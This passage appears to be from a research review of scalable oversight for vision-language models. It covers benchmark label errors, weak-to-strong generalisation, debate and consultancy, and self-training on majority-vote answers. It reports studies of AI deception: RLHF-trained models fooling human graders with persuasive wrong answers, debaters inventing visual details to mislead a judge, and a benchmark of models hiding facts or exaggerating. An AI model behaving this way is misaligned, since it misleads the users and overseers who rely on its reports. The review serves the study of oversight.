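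Northcutt and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021. On mislabelled images, larger classifiers matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and were less accurate once people had corrected the labels. The corrections did not change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet, because mislabelled images were a small part of the test. The order of models also hardly changed on a corrected subset of *SAFIRE*, although they scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on it.

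Correcting the labels in POPE changed the ranking of models, because the errors had favored models that say "yes" too readily. Nearly a tenth of the original "yes" labels are wrong. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of the questions, ranked first of 17 models on the original labels and tenth on the corrected ones. On the version of the test with randomly chosen absent objects, the correction raised its count of false alarms from 60 to 111. Ovis2-4B, which answered "yes" 46% of the time, ranked first on the corrected labels.

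### Mistakes that are not the model's

As a model improves, wrong labels account for more of its apparent mistakes. In a yes/no test with independent errors, the share of disagreements in which the model is right and the label is wrong is

ae ÷ [ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)]

If 5% of the labels are wrong, label errors account for 17% of the apparent mistakes of a model with 80% accuracy, 50% at 95%, and 84% at 99%. A developer trying to fix the 99% model's apparent mistakes would mostly be studying errors made by the annotators.

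This has already happened on POPE. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image and passes harder ones on for closer inspection. By the original labels, 234 of its single-view answers were wrong. Neuhaus and Hein's corrections make 137 of those answers right and remove another 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 wrong. Wrong labels therefore explain 71% of the 193 apparent mistakes on unambiguous questions. The system was 98% accurate on its single-view answers, and about 6% of POPE's labels are wrong when ambiguous questions are excluded. At those rates, the formula predicts that wrong labels would explain about 76% of apparent mistakes.

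Selecting images that models find difficult raises the share of wrong labels further. ImageNet-Hard is a set of such images, half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 32% of the checkable ImageNet images in this set have no correct label, whereas 12% of labels in the full ImageNet validation set are wrong. Some of these images are hard only because correct answers are marked wrong. A model's low score on a deliberately difficult test is therefore weak evidence that people still outperform it, unless someone has checked the labels.

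### Grading answers that a model has written

Annotators who grade a model's answers can misread the image, and they can also be misled by the answers, because training may have made the answers more persuasive without making them more correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. The models were trained on people's preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with no intention of making them deceptive. Human graders had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After RLHF the models were no better at the tasks, but the graders' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approved, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programming tasks.

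These experiments used text and code, and no equivalent with images seems to have been published. The effect could be smaller for ordinary photographs, because anyone can see at a glance whether a photograph contains a dog. But it could be just as large for a scan or a dense chart, where a grader with a few minutes has little choice but to rely on the model's explanation.

The closest evidence with images comes from Yasunaga and colleagues, who had experts read model answers to exam and mathematics questions about pictures. All the answers reached the correct result, but the experts rejected about 40% of them for flawed reasoning. Careful experts can therefore find faults that checking the final answer would miss. It is unknown how many faults the experts missed, or how well a crowd worker with less time and knowledge would have done.

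## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger model?

A model that learns from a weaker model's labels usually ends up more accurate than the weaker model, but less accurate than if it had learned from gold labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. It has worked on text, photographs and drawings, but the effect nearly disappears when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar kinds of image. These experiments also used small models as supervisors, not people.

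### Three training runs

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to find out how people could supervise a model that is better than they are. They used a weak model in place of the people:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on gold labels. Then have it label new examples, some of which it gets wrong.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on those flawed labels.
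3. Train another copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a fraction of 0.6. A fraction of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as gold labels, and a negative fraction means the student did worse than its supervisor.

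The main tests used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of yes/no questions about text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when the supervisor was close to their size, but almost nothing when it was tiny. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where they usually recovered about 10%.

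The chatbot task comes closest of the three to measuring what people want, so weak supervision may be better at keeping a model accurate than at keeping it faithful to people's wishes. Burns and colleagues do not settle why. Perhaps a student model can use its other knowledge to tell that an answer is false, but has less evidence to tell when a label is wrong about what a reader wanted. Extra training on the replies, without the preferences, raised the recovered share by 10 to 20 points.

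The researchers also ran a smaller experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The students were two newer networks that had learned from images alone, using a method called DINO. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs, and the researchers trained a final classification layer for each student on those labels. On 10,000 other photographs, the smaller student scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, recovering 58% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that ceiling. The larger student scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 42% of its gap.

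Even this ceiling doesn't represent the truth, because some of these photographs have wrong labels, as Volkov and colleagues found. AlexNet had learned from labels collected in much the same way, so some of the answers it passed on may have repeated the annotators' mistakes and still counted as correct on the test.

### Why a student can surpass its teacher

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 photographs of herons and calls 300 of them egrets. The student has already learned from pretraining that herons look alike. If the 300 errors are random, nothing in the pictures separates the mislabelled herons from the rest. The student then fits the labels best by giving every photograph the more common label, "heron", and gets all 1,000 right.

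Now suppose the supervisor mislabels exactly the 300 herons that stand in shade. A student that can detect shade can fit the supervisor's labels perfectly by learning to label shaded herons as egrets. Its accuracy then stays at 70%, the same as the supervisor's.

Burns and colleagues varied the pattern of the supervisor's errors while keeping their number the same. When they flipped gold labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. It hardly improved on a supervisor that used only some of the student's own features, whose errors it could reproduce exactly. In the most extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, which made copying trivial, and the average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

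Students in the ordinary experiments also copied some of their supervisors' errors. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if the two shared some mistakes.

A student can score well and still copy many of its supervisor's errors. In the example with a 60% supervisor and a 72% student, if the student keeps 90% of the supervisor's correct answers on 100 yes/no questions, it gets 54 of those right, and its other 18 correct answers must come from the 40 questions the supervisor got wrong. The student has recovered 60% of the gap but has still copied 22 of the 40 errors.

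Longer training can make the student copy more of its supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the recovered share of the performance gap by about 15 points on the text tasks, but finding that peak requires gold labels.

### Rewarding the student's confidence

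To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for keeping its own answer. Their confidence loss is

(1 − α) · CE(student, supervisor's label) + α · CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student assigns less probability to the target. The student's "own answer" is its current prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight α starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

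Suppose the student assigns a 90% probability to yes, and the supervisor assigns 30%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%, which changes its answer to no. Setting α to 0.5 trains the student partly on its own answer, which counts as 100% yes. The target becomes 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100% = 65%, so the student's probability falls but it still answers yes.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also relied on knowing that half of the correct answers were yes, because the researchers chose the rounding threshold to produce that balance. That balance is hard to arrange for a task with hundreds of categories and does not apply to written descriptions.

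Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, adapted the loss for image classifiers. They replaced α with a weight that changes from image to image:

β(x) = exp(CE(student, own answer)) ÷ [exp(CE(student, own answer)) + exp(CE(student, supervisor's answer))]

The stated aim is for the student to rely on itself when it is confident and on the supervisor when it is not. But the printed formula does something different. If p is the probability that the student gives to its own favourite category and q the probability that it gives to the supervisor's choice, the formula simplifies to

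β(x) = q ÷ (p + q)

Since q can't be larger than p, the student's own answer never gets more than half of the weight. If the student assigns 90% probability to "heron" and 5% to "egret", a supervisor's label of "egret" gets about 95% of the weight. Putting the other term in the numerator would produce the behaviour the paper describes, so the formula may contain a misprint.

The new loss accounts for only a small part of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a supervisor with 66.9% accuracy trained a student to 74.7% with the new loss. The same kind of student reached 80.4% when trained on gold labels, so the new loss closed 58% of the gap between the supervisor and gold-label training. But ordinary training on the supervisor's predictions reached 73.3%, and the original confidence loss reached 74.5%. On ImageNet, a supervisor with 80.4% accuracy trained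 a student to 82.5% with the new loss and 82.3% without it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Guo and colleagues also claim that weak supervision can beat training on a full set of gold labels, but in those runs the student received the gold labels too. And their supervisors seem to have labelled images they had trained on, where they would make fewer mistakes than on new ones. In the OpenAI experiments, the supervisors labelled new examples.

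### Class prototypes for CLIP

Li and colleagues ran the experiment on a vision-language model, with CLIP as the student and small image classifiers as supervisors. They used DomainNet, a collection of pictures of 345 kinds of common objects in six styles, and treated each style as a separate task. The supervisor learned from gold labels on the training set, then labelled four fifths of the test set. The researchers trained CLIP on most of those labels and used the rest to tune its settings.

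Their method, class prototype learning, leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged. It trains only a list of numbers for each category, called a prototype, which starts out as CLIP's embedding of the words "a photo of a" followed by the category's name. The student compares an image's embedding with every prototype by cosine similarity and converts the similarities into probabilities. Training then adjusts the prototypes to reduce

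Σ p_w(i) · log(p_w(i) ÷ p_s(i))

where p_w(i) is the probability that the supervisor gives to category i, p_s(i) is the student's, and the sum runs over all categories. The sum is zero when the student and the supervisor give the same probabilities, so unlike the confidence loss, this method never rewards disagreement.

These are the accuracies for each style, with the gap recovered worked out from them:

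| Style | Supervisor | Best other method | Class prototypes | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.2% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 74.3% | 84% |
| Infographics | 31.7% | 36.0% | 46.1% | 50.8% | 75% |
| Paintings | 67.9% | 68.6% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 90% |
| Quick drawings | 46.7% | 48.2% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 39% |
| Photographs | 85.1% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 85.3% | Not meaningful |
| Sketches | 52.3% | 60.2% | 64.0% | 66.6% | 82% |

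Class prototypes averaged 64.74%, 3.67 points above the next-best method. For photographs, the ceiling is only a quarter of a point above the supervisor, so the student's small lead over the supervisor would count as recovering 129% of the gap. The other ceilings may also be too low, since the supervisor learned from nearly three times as many gold labels as the ceiling run did. Training the ceiling runs on more gold labels would probably raise the ceilings and lower the recovered shares.

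A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues do not report how accurate CLIP was before any further training. The prototypes start as CLIP's own category embeddings, so the student begins with CLIP's existing ability. The supervisor's labels added only three points if CLIP could already classify 70% of the clipart, and lowered its accuracy if it could already classify 75%. Burns and colleagues made this comparison for chess puzzles and found that some students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without that training.

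Other results suggest that CLIP's starting ability matters a lot. When Li and colleagues tried five supervisors on the clipart, the supervisors' accuracy ranged from 51.3% to 69.5%, but the students' accuracy ranged only from 71.8% to 72.5%. Perhaps the supervisors' errors averaged out, but we would also expect similar student scores if the students could already classify most of the images correctly.

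Comparison with the rival method that has the best average result also suggests that much of the 3.67-point gain may come from preserving what CLIP had already learned, rather than from learning more from the supervisor. That rival trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, with much the same loss and about as many trainable parameters. Class prototypes differ mainly in using cosine similarity and starting from what CLIP had learned about the category names.

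The quick drawings, made by players of an online game, are a useful exception. Li and colleagues say that CLIP was poor at these before training, so it must have learned a lot from its supervisor. After training, it scored only 1.3 points above the supervisor, and class prototypes did slightly worse than the best other method.

### When weak labels do harm

In all of these experiments, the supervisor labelled the kind of image it had trained on. People don't always have that advantage. For example, a radiologist may have to read scans from an unfamiliar machine.

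Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor.

They then used AlexNet and a DINO student on three sets of images with more natural changes: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from a new hospital, and satellite images from a different period. On the wildlife photographs, the supervisor scored 43.8%, the student 46.8%, and the ceiling was 94.8%. On the satellite images, the student scored half a point below its supervisor. Students recovered an average of 1.8% of the gap on the three sets, compared with about 61% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The ceiling is hard to reach because it comes from gold labels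 for the new setting, which the supervisor never saw, but a developer whose annotators face unfamiliar images has the same problem.

The original confidence loss recovered only 2.8% of the gap, and the version by Guo and colleagues recovered 2.4%. RAVEN, a method by Jeon and colleagues, recovered 16% with three supervisors and 19% with five or seven. It trains the student on a weighted mixture of the supervisors' labels, starting with images on which all the supervisors agree and then adjusting the mixture weights and the student together.

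RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without gold labels to identify it. This could help when a developer doesn't know which annotators to trust. But the supervisors in the main experiments differed only in the random starting point of their training, and the researchers say this may not capture how much human annotators differ. Changing the weights also can't correct a mistake that every supervisor makes.

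A confidence loss can even make a student worse than its supervisor, because it reinforces the student's predictions whether or not they are right. When Li and colleagues used the original version to train a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings, accuracy fell to 18.4% on infographics and 30.6% on quick drawings, 13 and 16 points below the supervisor.

Ideally, the student would train on its own answers only when they are correct. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to do this for text. They checked the student's answers to a separate set of questions against gold labels, and used the results to train a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a given question correctly. When the classifier's estimate was high enough, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the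 labels of similar questions.

With GPT-2 supervising a much larger student, this recovered 65%, 15% and 35% of the gap on three tasks, compared with 46%, 4% and 21% for ordinary training. On the second task, yes/no questions about a passage, students trained with either of the two earlier confidence losses were less accurate than GPT-2.

The selective method still needs gold labels, and it depends on the classifier working on new tasks. A classifier trained on one set of science questions worked well on another set, but it was no better than chance at predicting which mathematics problems the student could solve. Lang and colleagues did not test images, but the same problem could arise there. For example, a classifier trained to predict when a model will recognise an animal might not predict when the model will miscount a herd.

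Simpler fixes mostly have not helped much either. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. Limiting changes to the student's weights, adding noise to the labels and rephrasing the questions did not clearly help, although the researchers did not fully tune these methods. Passing labels along a chain of increasingly large models helped with chess, but not with preferences.

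All of these methods try to make better use of labels that the supervisor has already given. Other approaches would change the labels, either by showing the supervisor arguments before it labels or by asking it to label only easy questions.

### Is a small model a good stand-in for people?

The analogy fails if human errors are easier to copy than a small model's errors, an objection Burns and colleagues raise. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students. But a model that learns from human writing may become very good at predicting what people would say, and could then learn to give the annotator's answer even when it could give a better one.

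For images, the evidence supports this worry. In Kisel and colleagues' check of ImageNet, the classifier trained on ImageNet's labels reproduced far more of the wrong ones than general vision-language models did. So a strong image model can learn the systematic errors in a human-made data set. It may more easily avoid learning AlexNet's mistakes, because many of them probably come from AlexNet's limited ability to process an image, which a better network does not share. But when people confuse two similar snakes, the resemblance is in the image, so the student model can detect it too.

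Another objection is that the student may have learned the answers in pretraining. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and DomainNet's categories are common objects that appear in many captions. In effect, CLIP had received good human supervision before the weak supervisor labelled anything. It would not have had such supervision for a diagnosis that no radiologist can make, because nobody could have written that diagnosis in a caption.

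Burns and colleagues respond that a supervisor only needs to bring out what the student already knows. Their image experiment is the best evidence that this can work without human answers in the pretraining data, because the DINO students were pretrained without labels or captions and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. But people can easily recognise most of the objects in those photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that a supervisor can bring out knowledge that people lack.

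The students are also not superhuman in the relevant sense. The ceiling is the performance reached by training on gold labels, so a student that recovers the whole gap only does as well as if it had been trained on them. Calculating the gap recovered also requires gold labels, so a developer without reliable labels could not tell a student that had recovered 80% of the gap from one that had fallen below its supervisor.

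Li and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that the problem they want to solve "has not yet emerged", that they have no superintelligent model to study, and that methods that work in their simulation may fail in the real situation.

Burns and colleagues defend such simulations by arguing that earlier research was further from the real problem, because it was theoretical, limited to toy problems, or about people supervising models weaker than themselves. With a small model as the supervisor, researchers can already measure failures, then remove the differences from the real case one at a time. The experiments with unfamiliar images removed one of these differences, and most of the benefit disappeared. That result is discouraging for the methods, but it supports using the simulation, which was realistic enough to reveal their weakness.

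Researchers could now remove the biggest difference by using people as the weak supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggested in 2023 that third-grade children could provide the labels. Adults could now provide them for some image tasks, because the best models outscore college seniors on exam questions with pictures and radiology trainees on hard scans. A researcher could train such a model on the trainees' diagnoses and score it against confirmed diagnoses. The study would also need to report the model's accuracy before training, because a developer whose model already outperforms its annotators could skip training on their labels.

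## Can debate help a judge who cannot see the image?

Debate can help a judge who cannot see the image, but the gain is small when one of the debaters is already fairly good. Adhikari and Lapata had pairs of vision-language models debate questions they had answered differently. A judge that read only their arguments was right more often, on average, than the debaters. But the judge was a larger model than the debaters, and the study does not show how well it would have done without reading the debate.

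### Debate and consultancy

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labelled each example without help. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed showing the supervisor arguments before it decides. Two models each answer a question and take turns making short statements, then the supervisor, acting as judge, picks the winner. Training rewards a model only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and the judge only has to settle the last point in dispute.

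Suppose a judge cannot reliably count a large flock of birds in a photograph. One model claims there are 22 birds and the other claims 25. The first must split its count, for example into 12 birds on the left and 10 on the right, and its opponent says which half is wrong. They keep halving the disputed area until it holds three or four birds, and the judge looks at that area. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers, with the judge checking a few sums and a single number.

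Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In the strict version, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have given anyway. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

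"Debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a problem to reach a better joint answer. *WISE* does this for mathematical problems with images. These methods do not test whether a weaker judge can supervise stronger models.

### Why hide the image?

In 2018, models could not yet argue well in ordinary language, and researchers had no debaters that knew more than people. According to the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the researchers worked around this by showing the full image only to the debaters, which gave them more knowledge than the judge rather than more ability.

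The images were handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and the judge was a small classifier that could identify a digit from six of its pixels. Two debaters each declared a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate, even though the lying debater had chosen half of them. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Some of the gain may come from the format, since the declared digits narrow the possibilities from ten to two.

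The debaters could choose to reveal misleading pixels but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues say debate works only if what the debaters reveal must be true. For example, two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

### The first test with modern models

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks. One task used images, with questions from MMMU, a collection of college-level exam questions, cut down to two answer options. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only one of their models that could process images, so it served as both debaters and the judge. The judge also saw the image, so it had the same information and ability as the debaters.

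After three rounds of debate, the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly from its accuracy alone (p = 0.11). According to the paper's main text, consultancy was significantly worse than the other methods on this task, but according to an appendix, the difference between debate and consultancy was not clear for images.

The text tasks were more informative because the judges were often weaker than the debaters. When the researchers hid an article from the judge, the judge usually did better with debate than without it, but giving the judge the article worked better than debate. When nothing was hidden, debate helped weaker judges a little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better without it.

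When a consultant chose its own answer, the judge tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. Debate had one advantage here, because an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices, though somewhat worse at accepting right ones. This matters for training because consultancy would risk reinforcing the model's existing mistakes if a developer used the judge's verdicts as rewards.

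### A judge that reads but does not see

Kenton and colleagues suggested giving debaters and judges access to different kinds of input, and Adhikari and Lapata did this with images. Their procedure has three steps:

1. **Find disagreements.** Four openly available models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answer questions from three tests: MME, which asks yes/no questions about images, and the multiple-choice parts of MMMU and of MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. For each of the six possible pairs, the researchers keep the questions that the two models answer differently.
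2. **Hold two rounds of argument.** Each model defends its own answer with observations from the image. In the second round, it responds to its opponent's arguments.
3. **Ask a text-only judge.** A language model with 32 billion parameters reads the question, the arguments and a description of the image from each debater. It rates every observation for relevance, acceptability and credibility, keeps those with full marks, and checks them against the same debater's description. It then picks an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it may reject both debaters' answers.

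None of this needs gold labels, which the researchers used only to score the results. The number of debates implies that an average pair disagreed on about 28% of the questions from MME, 50% from MathVista and 59% from MMMU.

The accuracies below are for the questions on which each model disagreed with another. In consultancy, the judge heard only one model, which defended its own answer.

| Model | Before judging | With consultancy | With debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
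|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 0.6 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 3.3 points |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 7.0 points |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 12.8 points |

Molmo-O's gain of almost 29 points is less impressive given that Molmo-O was the weakest of the four models. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. If all the questions had been yes/no, Molmo-O's opponents would have been right 69.3% of the time, and a judge that always ruled against Molmo-O would have beaten the actual judge. But many questions were multiple-choice, where both models can be wrong, so the opponents' real accuracy was probably lower.

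Qwen2.5-VL alone is a better baseline, because a developer could simply trust the strongest model. Debate beat it by 5.5 points, but consultancy beat it by 4.9, so hearing both sides added only 0.6 points. Adhikari and Lapata also report that judging made answers worse when one debater was much more accurate than the other, as with Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME. The judge probably overruled the better model too often.

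Debate looks better than consultancy when the developer does not know which model to trust. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. In debate, the models' win rates roughly matched their accuracy, and the judge was right about 59% or 60% of the time on every model's disagreements.

The results lack a comparison with the judge's accuracy when it sees no arguments. The earlier MMMU results showed that a model can answer some of these questions from the text alone, and a 32-billion-parameter judge may know more about college subjects than either debater. To show that debate helps, the researchers would also have to give the judge the two image descriptions without the debate.

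### Errors that nobody debates

Suppose two models disagree on 30% of questions, and judging is 5 points more accurate on those questions than trusting the better model. Overall accuracy then rises by

0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points

because the judge changes nothing on the other 70%.

On 1,000 questions, the models might agree on 700 and both be wrong on 140 of these. If the better model gets 165 of the 300 disputed questions right, it scores 725 in total. A judge that gets 180 of them right raises the total to 740. Even a perfect judge could raise it only to 860, because it never reviews the 140 shared errors.

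The audit of MMStar found that shared errors are common. Adhikari and Lapata found that more accurate models disagreed less, which leaves fewer questions to debate. Like debate, a majority vote would accept a wrong answer that all the models give.

A developer could instead assign an opponent to every answer, as Kenton and colleagues did. The judge would then review answers that both models got wrong, but a model would also have to argue against many correct answers. A judge that is right only 60% of the time could do more harm than good, because it would sometimes overturn answers that both models had got right.

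### Training on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata also used the verdicts as training data. The 32-billion-parameter model rewrote each verdict as an explanation of the answer, as if the writer could see the image. The researchers then fine-tuned two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, to produce such explanations from the image and question. Of the two, only LLaVA-OneVision had taken part in the debates. In each run, the researchers tested the model on a data set left out of its training.

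| Model and training | MMMU | MME | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, before | 33.5% | 69.1% | 33.7% | 45.3% |
| After consultancy | 33.3% | 59.3% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| After debate | 36.6% | 75.4% | 44.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, before | 46.4% | 74.6% | 68.5% | 63.2% |
| After consultancy | 47.7% | 80.3% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| After debate | 51.1% | 82.1% | 69.4% | 67.5% |

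These results are more encouraging than the verdicts. Imitating a larger model's style of reasoning doesn't seem to explain all of the students' gains, because the same larger model also wrote the consultancy explanations. Students trained on those scored lower than students trained on debates, by 8.7 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision. After debate training, LLaVA-OneVision also beat the best debater's original MMMU score of 46.8%.

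However, the gain may partly reflect the larger model's knowledge, which a developer would not have if the judge really were weaker. The training may also have made the students' descriptions less faithful to the images. The explanations describe visual details with confidence, although their author never saw the image, so when a debater invented a detail and the judge accepted it, the student learned to assert it. The study did not test for this effect, since it measured only whether final answers were correct.

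### Being blind is different from being less able

The preprint abstract of Adhikari and Lapata's *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* describes weaker models supervising stronger ones. The published version (2025) instead describes "blind" models supervising "sighted" ones, which is more accurate because the judge lacked the image but was more than four times the debaters' size.

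Unlike a blind judge, a human supervisor can usually see the image but may not know how to interpret it. A radiology trainee, for example, may not know what a shadow on a scan means. People also remain much better than models at counting objects and tracing lines, so hiding the image would remove their main advantage. An experiment with a blind judge therefore imitates a supervisor who lacks information, but not one who sees the same image as the model and understands less of it.

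*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar point about text. Hiding information from a judge does not weaken its reasoning, and when nothing is hidden, debate has not significantly outperformed asking a weak model directly. If debate helps a judge who cannot see the image, that may be only because the debaters told the judge what they saw.

Even as a test of passing on information, the image experiment is harder than its text counterparts. When Kenton and colleagues hid an article from the judge, software checked whether the debaters' quotations appeared in it. Adhikari and Lapata's judge had no such check and had to rely on descriptions written by the models whose claims were in dispute.

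In one published debate, the question was whether New Jersey had a higher value than Georgia on a map of hospital beds. One debater answered no because Georgia was darker, and the other answered yes because New Jersey was darker. In the second round, each reversed its account of the colours but still defended its original answer. Anyone who could see the map could have settled the question by looking at the two states, but a blind judge could notice only that both debaters had contradicted themselves.

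Checking for contradictions catches some errors. In another case, the judge distrusted a debater that counted cars in a picture after describing only clouds and sky. But a debater that invents a car and includes it in both its description and its count would pass this check. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description can mislead the judge, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

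*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers some evidence that it matters whether the judge checks the claims made in a debate. The experiments used programming and logic problems, and the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed the answer, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. Debate helped on three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. On those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. On the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said.

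Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the more successful pairings also used more capable models. But the results suggest that developers could improve debate about images by giving the judge a way to check one specific objection, and that they could use fewer rounds of argument. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

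### Arguing from visible evidence

*Debate with Images*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a method in which several AI agents debate the same case from opposing viewpoints and support their claims with concrete visual evidence. The aim is to expose misleading answers that a single AI judge might miss.

The study is about deception more than accuracy. Its benchmark, MM-DeceptionBench, contains situations in which a model may understand an image correctly but still mislead the user, for example by hiding an important fact, exaggerating what it can see or inventing a detail. A model that does this fails to do what the user wants, which is to report what it noticed in the image. A model that mistakes a sidewinder for a Saharan horned viper is not being deceptive, so a method that detects deception won't necessarily catch such mistakes.

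Visual evidence also helps only as far as the judge can interpret it. If the debaters disagree about whether a picture contains a car, pointing to where the car should be may settle the dispute. But if they agree that a scan contains a shadow and disagree about whether it is a tumour, pointing to the shadow does not help a judge who cannot recognise tumours. The debaters would then have to break the diagnosis down into features the judge can check, which may not be possible for some expert judgments.

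### What happens when people judge?

Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Adhikari and Lapata used human judges. The closest example with a human judge and images is an informal game that OpenAI described in 2018. Two people saw a photograph and argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog, while a third person judged without seeing it. The debaters could lie, but each could reveal one genuine pixel to the judge. The honest player tended to win, though OpenAI gave no scores and the debaters were people, not models.

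The evidence from text is better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI models, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose between two statements. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while consultancy made no significant difference.

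The improvement is substantial, but guessing would give 50%. The reported percentages fit a group of 92 judges, and with that many, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Debate corrected many false beliefs, but an individual judge's verdict was still not a reliable label. A weighted vote across several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Carro and colleagues also tried AI models as judges, with mixed results. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Since people and models can respond differently to the same kind of debate, Adhikari and Lapata's results with a text-only model judge are weak evidence about how a person would do, with or without the image.

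## Can a model learn from its own answers?

A vision-language model can learn from its own answers, at least for a while. Some models have become several percentage points more accurate on mathematics questions with pictures by training on whichever answer they gave most often. This avoids annotators' mistakes because the model supplies the labels, but its own mistakes can still hold it back. If training goes on too long, the model may repeatedly give the same wrong answers. Much of the gain also seems to come from more consistently giving answers the model could already find.

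### Training on the majority vote

The method that Wei and colleagues tested, MM-UPT, starts from questions with images but no answers. It repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a question several times, reasoning afresh each time.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although a model produced it.
3. Each answer that matches the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
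4. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages and updates the model.

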